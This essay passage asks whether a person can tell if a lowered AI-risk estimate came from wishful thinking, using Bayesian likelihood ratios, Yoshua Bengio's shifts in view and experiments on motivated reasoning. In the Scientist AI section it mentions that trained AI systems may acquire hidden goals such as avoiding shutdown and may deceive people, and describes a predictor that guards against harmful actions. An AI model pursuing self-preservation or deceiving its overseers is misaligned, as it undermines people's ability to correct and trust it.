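# Can You Tell Whether Your Own Change of Mind About AI Risk Was Wishful?

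## Motivated reasoning, introspection and what would count as a test

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe. They often call this risk estimate p(doom). Mara, an invented example, put hers at 30% in January, when she was sleeping badly. In April she read a long, hopeful essay about how AI companies test and monitor their systems, found it persuasive, and began to sleep better. In June a friend asks for her estimate, and she says 10%. The friend wonders whether the essay lowered it or her wish to sleep well did. Mara doesn't know and would like to find out.

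A change like hers is a comforting revision, meaning that it lowers the risk estimate and also brings relief. The term leaves open whether the relief helped cause the change.

Mara defines catastrophe as AI causing human extinction before 2100, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many people who quote a p(doom) are less exact, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that loose wording accounts for some of the disagreement. Finding a basis for such a number is harder than defining it. Car insurers count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical model that extends to big ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that forecasters of extinction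 by AI have neither a record of similar events nor a theory to calculate from. These forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and the estimates of different groups can differ by a factor of 250.

A person's judgement also depends on exactly which question they are answering. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the probability of a star on the next roll is a third. The share of the die that you know has a star is one face, or a sixth. The share that could have a star is four faces, or two thirds, because the three unseen faces might all have one. All three answers are reasonable, and people easily slide from one question to another. If Mara was thinking in January about how plausible a catastrophe was, and in June about how strong the evidence for one was, her number could have dropped without any change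 in her view. From here on, we assume that she answered the same question both times.

### How a wish gets into a belief

In motivated reasoning, what a person wants to be true influences what they conclude, usually without their knowing it. Much of the research goes back to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). It argued that people cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But what they want influences which memories come to mind and which rules of thumb seem to apply as they build that case. Someone who wants to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and so feels justified in being confident. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have built the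 opposite case if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

So Mara, having finished the essay, may remember technological alarms that came to nothing. Those memories can all be accurate, but they may be a biased sample if she didn't also recall alarms that proved justified.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes the same process as a shift in the standard of proof. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) explains that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. Almost any claim can pass the first test and fail the second, because nearly every claim has some support and nearly all evidence has a flaw. When asked outright which standard was right for settling a factual question, people tended to pick whichever suited the answer they wanted. Mara could have applied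 the easier standard to the hopeful essay and the harder one to a gloomy reply, and felt fair-minded throughout.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two limits on motivated reasoning. People need a respectable justification for what they want to believe, and there is little point in believing something that reality will soon contradict, such as that you are a gifted athlete when the next race will show otherwise. Both limits are weak for AI risk. Able people have published serious arguments for both high and low estimates, so a justification is always available, and Mara will face no test this summer that could show 10% to be too low. Wishful revisions should therefore be easy to make on this subject, which gives her a reason to take her friend's question seriously but doesn't prove the friend right.

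Wishes can also make people more pessimistic. Someone might keep their estimate high out of loyalty to worried friends or a desire to seem clear-sighted. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment among people who work on AI safety. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, lists six speakers who blame complacency on denial of unsettling risks, and one who blames talk of extinction on male status anxiety. Mara's January estimate of 30% may therefore also have been biased by what she wanted to believe.

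### What Mara can see by looking inward

Her obvious first move is introspection, which means finding out about one's own mind by attending to one's thoughts and feelings. Sackur's *Introspection* (2026) defines it broadly, as the ability to access one's own mental life. Philosophers tend to define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to what is going on in the mind now, or was a moment ago. Knowing that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, for example, would count as memory instead.

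Under that restriction, Mara can introspect in June on her relief, and perhaps on the small lift she feels when she thinks of the essay, but not on why her estimate moved in April. To work that out, she has to draw inferences from what she remembers, which is roughly what her friend is doing too, with fewer memories to go on. People also call this introspection in everyday speech, and it is usually what they mean when they say they searched themselves and found no motive.

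Looking inward in April, with the essay open in front of her, probably wouldn't have helped Mara much. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, conclude from a large body of research that introspection reveals some of a person's current thoughts and feelings but never gives direct access to the unconscious processes behind them. People infer the rest, building a coherent story about themselves. Mara would have noticed that the argument seemed persuasive, but so does a mediocre argument that a tired person badly wants to accept. The story she then tells about her reasons may be correct. If it is sincere but wrong, psychologists call it confabulation.

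Introspection can still be useful for some things. Sackur cites research in which people could report where their attention had gone during a search, but leaves open whether that ability has much in common with knowing one's own motives. Mara's ability to say whether her mind wandered while she read is therefore only weak evidence that she can say why she was convinced.

A resolve to be scrupulous may also come too late. Mara made hers in June, two months after she read the essay. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others, but only if they were told this before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they made their judgement, had no effect.

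### Cause, support and accuracy

Even if Mara somehow learned that a wish had caused her to revise her estimate, she still wouldn't know whether to go back to 30%. Her friend conflates three questions: whether a wish caused the revision, whether the evidence supports the new estimate, and whether the estimate is accurate.

Whether a wish caused the revision and whether the evidence supports it are separate questions. Suppose the essay described a real advance in monitoring that Mara had not heard of and that undercut her main reason for worry, but she read to the end only because it was cheering, and would have closed a gloomy piece after two paragraphs. The wish caused the revision, because without it she would still be at 30%. The evidence still supports the revision, provided that the pieces she skipped held nothing to outweigh the advance. A different Mara, who slept soundly all year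 and had no stake in the answer, might come down to 10% because she misread a chart and took a figure for one year as a figure for the century. Her estimate would be unsupported even though no wish influenced it.

Either Mara might turn out to be right, though the second would be right by luck. It is also hard to judge a forecast's accuracy from a single event. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, someone who put the risk at 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who put it at 30% will have given it a 70% chance. Even waiting until then would tell us little about whether Mara's estimate in June was more accurate than her estimate in January.

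Researchers face a similar problem. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so a biased reading of new evidence may come from the belief alone. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained this way. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate belief from desire. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study, and only some of them knew its result. Both belief and desire biased the ratings. A sceptic can still reply that participants believed the policy worked because they supported it, or the reverse.

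Wishful thinking is a little easier to separate from the influence of prior belief in Mara's case than in the usual political one, because in January her belief and her wish pointed in opposite directions. Someone who put the risk at 30% and merely favoured arguments that fit that view should have been critical of the hopeful essay. If Mara was lenient, her old estimate doesn't explain why, though other beliefs might, such as a long-standing trust in the essay's author.

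Theorists also disagree about what counts as fair reading. Some hold that a person with well-founded views is right to suspect a flaw in an argument against those views. Others reply that the quality of evidence does not depend on who likes it, and that people should judge it accordingly. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this as a disagreement about norms, which experiments cannot settle. Mara's better sleep may be good in itself, but it does not answer any of the three questions.

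### Diagnostic value

Introspection is supposed to reveal what caused Mara's revision. Wishes and evidence can both contribute, so the revision counts as motivated if she would have stayed close to 30% without the wish. A proposed check is useful only if its result would differ between a motivated revision and an unmotivated one. Intelligence analysts have used the same idea to weigh signs of an approaching war. In the CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

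Diagnostic value puts a number on that difference. It is the probability of a result if the revision was motivated, divided by the probability of the same result if it was not. A value of 1 means the result tells Mara nothing. Higher values should make her more suspicious of herself, lower ones less. To use it, turn the starting probability into odds (the probability that the revision was motivated, divided by the probability that it was not) and multiply:

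odds after the result = odds before × diagnostic value

Doctors call this quantity the likelihood ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar test that comes back positive for 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of people without it, a ratio of 12. If one in ten people has diabetes, a positive result raises the probability that a person has it from 10% to 57%, and a negative result lowers it to about 5%.

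The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Mara starts at 50% that her revision was motivated, which is odds of 1. She spends an evening looking inward and finds no motive. Suppose that people in her position find no motive 90% of the time when their revision was motivated and 95% of the time when it was not. The first figure is high because people rarely notice when a wish is influencing them, and most think themselves less biased than others. The diagnostic value is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so her odds fall from 1 to 0.95, and the probability from 50% to about 49%.

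An evening of honest introspection has moved her by roughly one percentage point. It should move the friend, who started at 80%, only to 79%. In this example, introspection correctly clears 95% of unmotivated revisions, but it also clears nearly all the motivated ones.

If Mara had found a motive, that would have been stronger evidence than finding none. On the same figures, a search finds a motive 10% of the time when one was at work and 5% of the time when none was. That is a diagnostic value of 2, which would raise her probability that a motive was at work from 50% to 67%. But she would rarely find one, whether or not it was there. Repeating the search wouldn't solve this. Ten independent searches that all found nothing would lower the probability to 37%, but hers wouldn't be independent, because the same person would be searching the same memories each time. Ten of them would count for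 closer to one independent search than to ten.

The fact that Mara now sleeps well isn't evidence of wishful thinking either, though her friend takes it that way, because she would also sleep well if the essay had simply been right. Every comforting revision brings relief by definition, so among such revisions, relief is equally likely whether or not the revision was wishful (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). Her bad nights before April, however, show how much she wanted a lower number, so they bear on whether 50% was the right starting point.

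A useful check would have to give different results for the two Maras. If some result turned up for 20% of motivated revisions and 80% of unmotivated ones, getting it would lower the probability that hers was motivated from 50% to 20%. Diagnostic value is the measure for all the cases that follow, from a well-known scientist's public change of mind to scored forecasts. Nobody has measured the two percentages for most of them, so the comparison often has to be a rough estimate of how easily a wishful person could have produced the same result.

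## Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind about AI risk in 2023 and 2026

Yoshua Bengio has publicly changed his mind about AI risk twice, and each time he said what he thought his reasons were. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped lay the foundations of today's AI. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023 he became much more worried about where AI was heading. By January 2026 he had become more hopeful, at least about one part of the problem.

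### Before and after ChatGPT

Bengio knew the arguments for worrying about AI long before he began to worry. His student David Krueger took the risks seriously, and Bengio read an advance copy of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually without absorbing what they meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

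He also had respectable reasons for staying calm. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He assumed that AI would bring society large benefits well before it became dangerous. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. By the time he wrote the essay, he was 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

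Bengio's view changed after new evidence arrived, but he doesn't think a lack of evidence fully explains his earlier calm. He wrote in the essay that people who face the thought that their work may be destructive tend to push it aside or end up "finding comfort in reassuring arguments". That autumn he told a journalist, in Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that he hadn't really wanted to look in uncomfortable places. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio himself raised the question of why he had paid so little attention to the risk. He answered that he had been working to make AI smarter, and that people want to feel good about their work. Wiblin asked whether he really thought that was the reason in his own case, and he said yes.

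Bengio's 2023 change of mind is hard to explain as wishful, because it made his life's work look dangerous, and he admitted that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. Other feelings may also have contributed. He told Wiblin that most people cannot overcome a misleading emotion by reason alone, and that love for his children countered his urge to look away. His love for them might have helped him see the evidence clearly or made it seem stronger than it was, and his account fits both possibilities.

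### Scientist AI and the optimism of 2026

Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He told her that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He credited the change to his research on a design he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025.

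Developers train today's chatbots to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks that both stages can give a system unintended goals, such as pleasing its user or avoiding shutdown, and that a system with hidden goals may deceive people. He proposes training a system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, which would make it a predictor with no goals.

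Companies could first use the predictor as a guardrail. When another AI system proposed an action, such as deleting some files, the predictor would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and the company's software would block the action if that probability was too high. By April, Bengio was also describing a version that would choose actions itself, based on the predictor's estimates of how likely each one was to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal.

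Bengio told Wiblin that he was growing more confident mainly because of mathematics. He had spent about eight months turning intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions. He said that if developers met these conditions, the chance of the system doing something bad of its own accord would be vanishingly small. Meeting the conditions would not stop people from using AI to do harm. Bengio now thought that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he could see a way to prevent the latter.

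His revision is therefore narrower than "more optimistic" suggests, because it concerns one route to catastrophe. Goldman's article gives no probability from before or after the change. Bengio has also continued to warn the public. BNN Bloomberg published *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* in September 2026, and CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* in November. Between the two, he doubted in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that governments would regulate in time. But he also wrote there that he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI under human control, and reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He can be confident that such a path exists and still fear that it won't be taken in time.

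### What other people can check

Nothing in the public record shows that a wish caused the 2026 change. Bengio gave a reason for it, and if the mathematics is sound, that reason should impress people with no stake in the answer. But a wish could have influenced him, because he had been desperate and his relief came from his own research at an organisation he had founded. He acknowledged to Goldman that few people who focus on catastrophic risk share his view.

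Bengio's optimism depends on several claims, some much easier to check than others. Any competent mathematician, even one who dislikes the idea, can check whether the guarantee follows from the conditions. Bengio had not published the proofs when he spoke to Wiblin, but he promised a paper so that people could look at the conditions and decide "whether they buy the math". Finding out whether engineers can meet those conditions in a large system requires experiments, and Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice. Experiments can also show whether the system would be as capable as its rivals. Bengio suggested that it might be more capable, but Wiblin was sceptical because companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that they hadn't seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in competing with each other to consider a different approach.

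We can only forecast whether Scientist AI will arrive in time and whether companies will adopt it. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. A hopeful person has the most room to believe what they want about these questions, because no proof or experiment can settle them in advance.

These checks mainly test whether the evidence supports Bengio's optimism, and only indirectly test what caused it. If the proof holds and its conditions are realistic, he would probably have become more hopeful even if he had not needed relief, which would count against wishful thinking. If reviewers found a gap that an expert of his standing would normally notice, there would be more reason to suspect wishful thinking. But even a perfect proof would not show whether the need for relief, or attachment to his own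 project, had made him too confident that LawZero will finish in time.

Bengio's sincerity is weak evidence, because he would say that the mathematics persuaded him whether or not relief had played a part. His behaviour in 2023 is better evidence. He told Wiblin that he had hoped somebody would reassure him and had talked to people who thought AI would turn out fine, but their arguments didn't convince him. He evidently doesn't accept every comforting argument, but he may be less critical of Scientist AI because it is his own idea.

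A critic might dismiss Bengio's hopefulness because he runs LawZero. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) examines what it takes to justify a charge like this. He borrows an example from David Christensen, in which the man beside you at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten. You discount his opinion when you learn that he is Aksel's father. Ballantyne then supposes that the father is also a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism, which gives you much less reason to dismiss him. To justify dismissing someone because they have an interest, you also need to have looked for anything that might counteract it.

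Bengio believes that he has fallen into wishful thinking before, he sought out people who disagreed with him, and he has promised to put his main claim in a form that others can refute. Nobody knows whether that is enough to offset his stake in the project, but a critic who mentions only the stake leaves out relevant evidence. Bengio owes the same care to the people whose motives he questions. He told Goldman that competition pushes AI companies towards a flattering image of their own work, and called this "motivated cognition". Wiblin finds it frustrating when people attribute his worries to reading too much science fiction.

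### Why people notice the motive afterwards

Bengio identified the motive behind his earlier calm about AI risk after he had stopped being calm. His October 2026 letter describes the motivated reasoning as something he used to do, and expresses confidence in what he believes now. We should expect this pattern from almost anyone, including people whose present beliefs are also motivated.

If Mara said, "I believe the risk is 10%, but only because it comforts me," she would be saying that she thinks 10% is about right but has no good reason to think so, because comfort has no bearing on whether the figure is right. She would probably soon either lose confidence in the figure or remember something in the essay that supports it, which would mean that comfort wasn't her only reason.

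The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out a similar oddity in sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. The oddity, known as Moore's paradox, disappears when the person or the tense changes, as in "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" or "It was raining, but I didn't believe it." Likewise, Mara's friend can say that Mara believes something only because it comforts her, and next year Mara may say that she used to. The comparison isn't exact, because Mara's sentence could be an honest report from someone whose mind is changing as she speaks, whereas it's hard to imagine anyone sincerely saying Moore's.

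Some philosophers have argued that nobody can regard a belief they currently hold as biased. Ballantyne takes no side, but he notes that if they are right, learning about the psychology of bias can only make you think that a belief you used to hold was biased, never that one you still hold is.

Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, gives a related explanation of why our present views look unbiased to us. Kelly says a bias is typically a systematic departure from a standard we ought to meet, such as accuracy. He compares an archer who misses in every direction with one whose faulty technique sends his arrows low and to the left. Only the second archer is biased, and a single arrow wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart.

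Mara estimates the risk at 10%, so she thinks that people who say 1% are too low and people who say 40% are too high. Her own estimate seems accurate to her because it matches what she believes. If she thought the risk was higher, she would have given a higher estimate. Kelly argues that it is rational, as well as natural, for our views on a subject to influence whom we consider biased about it, including ourselves. He thinks this also explains why people accused of bias so often accuse their accusers of it.

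Psychologists have found that introspection is bad at detecting bias. In the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and writes that even God could not have made us good at detecting our biases this way. He later qualified the claim in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Greco and other critics. He acknowledged that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research, and clarified what he had said about introspection to show that it was consistent with possibilities Greco had raised.

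The argument also leaves part of Mara's friend's question unanswered. It explains why Mara can't see her estimate as wrong, but not whether she can see that a wish produced it. Kelly himself holds that a biased process can have an unbiased outcome. Mara can easily believe both that 10% is right and that she would never have finished the essay if it had been gloomy. She only has trouble believing that the wish led her to the wrong number.

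Ballantyne explains why it is hard to catch oneself by comparing it to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's judgement without their noticing. About a century ago, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied hypoxia by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Two of them planned to stay for an hour at the lowest pressure they could safely bear. Onlookers saw that they were blue and could hardly stand, and let air back in, which prompted an indignant, barely legible note from inside. Haldane later wrote that he had always been confident of his own sanity, and realised "only afterwards" that he could not have been sane.

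A pilot who suspects she is short of oxygen should trust her fuel calculations less, even if they seem sound. Redoing them won't help, because she would be using the same brain. She needs an independent check, such as an oxygen detector. Ballantyne thinks people who know how easily bias goes unnoticed are in much the same position. He is unsure what could serve as their detector, but he points to journal editors as a model, because they hand decisions to others when they might be biased.

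Haldane could trust his later judgement because he was breathing normally again, but changing your mind doesn't restore your judgement in that way. Once you hold a new view, the old one looks mistaken and in need of an explanation, and a hidden motive is an easy explanation. A colleague of Bengio's with no stake in AI, who also expected human-level systems to be decades away, might have been just as calm in 2019 and just as alarmed in 2023. Bengio's account has also become starker. The 2023 essay describes at some length the arguments he used to find convincing. In the October letter, which urges employees of AI companies to reconsider their work, he says that he was "believing what I needed to believe". He may well be right, but giving up a belief makes it easier to admit to a motive for it, whether or not the motive was there.

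### Holding a belief while doubting its cause

People can hold a belief and still think there is some chance that a wish produced it, which is a good reply to the idea that nobody can see a current belief as motivated. Ballantyne mentions that parents readily admit to being biased about their own children, and presumably they still think their children are gifted. Bengio did something similar in 2023, when he wrote that cognitive biases were "most likely still involved in my own thinking". He was admitting to bias in his thinking in general, and Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) found in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* that people admit this more easily than bias in a particular judgement.

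Some invented figures show how this could work for a particular belief. Mara thinks that if she read the essay fairly, the evidence supports an estimate of 10%. If a wish influenced her reading, she guesses that a fair reading would have supported 25%. She puts the probability that a wish influenced her at 40%. Her estimate should then be:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25% = 16%

Her doubt should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 16%. She can then believe the 16% and still think there is a 40% chance that a wish affected how she read the essay, because she has already allowed for that chance. If she became certain that a wish had influenced her, she would raise her estimate to 25% and no longer believe the 10%. This is why a belief is unstable if she thinks she holds it only because it comforts her, but not if she thinks comfort may have had something to do with it.

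The reply therefore works, though part of Kelly's argument still holds. Mara can doubt how she arrived at her estimate, but she can't think that 16%, which already accounts for that doubt, is too low, because she would then raise it again.

To make the correction, Mara needs to know which way her wish would have pushed her, roughly how far, and how likely it is to have done so. Bengio's general remark in 2023 gave none of these, since a bias could have made him too worried or not worried enough. The direction is clearer for his change in 2026, because relief and attachment to Scientist AI would both have pushed him towards optimism. The probability is much harder to estimate. Mara can't get her 40% by examining her belief, because it would look about right to her whether or not her wish had influenced it. Like the pilot, she has to start from what is known about people in her situation, including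 how often a strong hope or fear changes what they believe.

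## Experiments showing that fear and hope change what people believe

To find out how often a strong wish changes a belief, researchers need to compare people who differ in what they want but not in anything else that matters. Such people are hard to find in everyday life. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, tend to be optimistic about their chances before they take a genetic test, and many put the test off. This may be wishful thinking, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* that nobody in that research varied how much people wanted good news, so the optimism might have another source, such as feeling well.

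Experimenters avoid the problem by randomly assigning who has a reason to want a particular conclusion. If a coin toss decides who is given something to fear, the frightened and calm groups will be alike on average in health, intelligence and earlier opinions. If the groups then draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and the difference is too large to be chance, the cause is either the fear or something that came with it.

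### Test strips and cards

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to a newspaper column by the psychologist Dan Gilbert, which appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who hoped to see green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student turned over more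 cards before stopping than people who didn't.

Everyone saw the same blank test strip, so the strip itself can't explain why some people waited longer, but surprise might. Most people assume they don't have a dangerous deficiency. When green meant healthy, a blank strip was therefore unexpected as well as unwelcome, and even someone who didn't care about the result would check an unexpected one more carefully. By changing what green meant, Ditto and Lopez changed both what people hoped for and what they expected.

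Dawson and colleagues used a puzzle with a right answer, which let them measure how well people reasoned. In its usual form, four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people turn over the 4 instead of the 7, though nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. Only about one person in five gets the puzzle right.

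For their version, the researchers gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, worded so that nearly everyone scored clearly high or clearly low. The students then had to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis by choosing cards, each of which stood for one man. The rule, assigned at random, was either that everyone with low scores had died early or that everyone with high scores had. Of the 24 students testing a rule that their own type died early, 11 (46%) chose the right cards, compared with 2 of the 20 (10%) testing a rule about the other type.

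A second experiment asked 80 students to test stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". Among students in the insulted group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. This is weaker evidence about wishes, because nobody can assign sex or ethnicity at random, and a woman who drives well already knows that the rule is false. But familiarity with the group doesn't explain the result, because students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest.

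In both experiments, people reasoned better about the unwelcome claim because they wanted the rule to be false and so looked for the card that could break it. If Mara did the same with gloomy articles in April, the flaws she found were probably real, and rechecking her objections would only confirm that they were sound. Any bias would lie in her failure to look for flaws in the hopeful essay. Dawson and colleagues also report from other work that people who want to reject a claim usually accept it in the end if the evidence is solid, so the experiments don't suggest that Mara would have resisted every gloomy argument, however strong.

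### Electric shocks

Engelmann and colleagues measured what people ended up believing, whereas waiting times and card choices show only how people treat evidence. Sixty people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and reported whether its stripes leaned left or right. In each round, if the stripes leaned in one particular direction, there was a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. The researchers set the shock's strength for each person at a level that person had rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale.

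The participants' answers did not affect the shocks, and they could win money by being accurate, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The dangerous direction switched between left and right over the 216 rounds, which allowed each participant's answers about safe and dangerous patches to be compared with each other. Poor eyesight or a habit of answering "left" therefore could not produce the gap.

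The gap was largest for the patches that were hardest to read, at about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for the easy and medium ones. The researchers then ran three online experiments in which people risked losing money instead of getting a shock. The gap was 17 points with the same kind of patch, 4 when people had to combine eight patches in their heads, and 8 when they judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Each time, it grew with the difficulty of the pattern. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 people, accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third.

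The threat tilted participants' answers towards "safe", which made them less accurate when the pattern was dangerous and more accurate when it wasn't. It doesn't seem to have simply rattled them. If it had, they should have done better when nothing was at stake than they did on average under threat, but their accuracy was almost identical in the dot experiment and only slightly better with the striped patches. Nor does the gap seem to come from participants believing, despite the instructions, that answering "safe" would keep them safe. Of those asked afterwards, 81% knew that their answers had made no difference, and the gap was about as large among them as among the rest.

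Earlier laboratory studies had often failed to find wishful thinking, and most of them had offered prizes rather than threats. So Engelmann and colleagues recruited another 600 people to compare the two. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good one did. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The people facing losses showed a gap of about 14 points, while those facing gains leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. Part of the pessimism may have been a hedge, since people who reported a bad pattern could still hope to win the accuracy bonus if no gain came. Fear seems to distort beliefs more reliably than hope does, at least on this kind of task, and Mara had much more fear than hope in January.

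### Paying people to be accurate

Economists often treat self-deception as a trade, in which people gain comfort and pay for it in mistakes. Engelmann and colleagues wrote the trade down as a formula for the amount of wishful thinking, W:

W = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

Z is how bad the shock would be, q is the chance that a shock follows a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from dread. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase when the threat is worse and decrease when the prize is bigger or the evidence is clearer.

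Only the prediction about clearer evidence held up throughout. In the first online experiment, raising the prize from 10p to £8 left the gap at about 17 points. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Participants took longer over their answers and said they were concentrating harder when the prize was large, so they did care about it, but they were no less wishful. The researchers suggest that people deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, without weighing what they might lose by it.

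The people judging dots had up to 40 seconds, long enough to count them, and nearly half counted at least some of the time. The larger prize reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time, so they had little room for wishful thinking.

Mara's resolve to be scrupulous works like a bigger prize. It will help when, as with the dots, she can count or check something, such as whether the essay quoted a safety test correctly or how many of the planted faults the company's monitoring caught. Her fear can most easily sway her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before 2100, because she can't work that out by counting.

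### The dispute over good news and bad news

Beliefs about the future are very different from judgments about a striped patch, and the best-known experiments on them are also the most disputed. In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. The researchers then told participants the average rate for people like them, and later asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. If people generally respond more to good news, a hopeful essay would have moved Mara further than an equally strong gloomy one.

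Punit Shah and colleagues argued in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that the pattern was a statistical artefact. A hypothetical case shows one way the scoring can go wrong. A man thinks that 20% of people suffer a burglary, and puts his own risk at 10% because he lives on the fourth floor. He then learns that the true average is 16%. The researchers count this as bad news because it is higher than his estimate for himself, but it is lower than the average he had in mind. If he still thinks he runs half the usual risk, he should lower his own estimate to 8%, and the researchers will record that he ignored bad news. Shah's group simulated people with no bias and found the same lopsided pattern. Their five experiments gave no evidence of optimistic updating.

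Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm* (2017) that those experiments had flaws too, and that the asymmetry survived once those flaws were corrected. For *Optimism Where There Is None* (2022), Jason Burton, Shah and colleagues ran the procedure with neutral events, where no news is good or bad. They reported that the results from 300 people were still lopsided and varied with the method of analysis. Because the procedure finds optimism even about neutral events, it can't establish that people are optimistic about bad ones such as burglary. Evidence from other kinds of news is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite one study that found no asymmetry for news about winning money, and conflicting results for news about people's own abilities.

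Sharot's group also reported, in *Updating Beliefs Under Perceived Threat* (2018), that the asymmetry disappeared in laboratory volunteers and on-duty firefighters when they felt threatened. This can be reconciled with the shock experiments because the threats were different. Firefighters waiting for a call were reading about unrelated misfortunes, whereas the Amsterdam participants were judging the pattern that signalled the shock. Mara was afraid of the thing she was reading about, so the shock experiments are closer to her case.

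### A calm reasoner who reaches the same belief

Even a reliable asymmetry would leave room for an innocent explanation. A Bayesian reasoner starts with some odds and multiplies them by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Mara started at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. Suppose the essay deserved to halve her odds, and her wish halved them again. She ends up with odds of 0.107, or about 10%. Now take a calm reader who started at 18% and halved the odds fairly. He also ends up at about 10%:

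(starting odds × evidence) × wish = (starting odds × wish) × evidence

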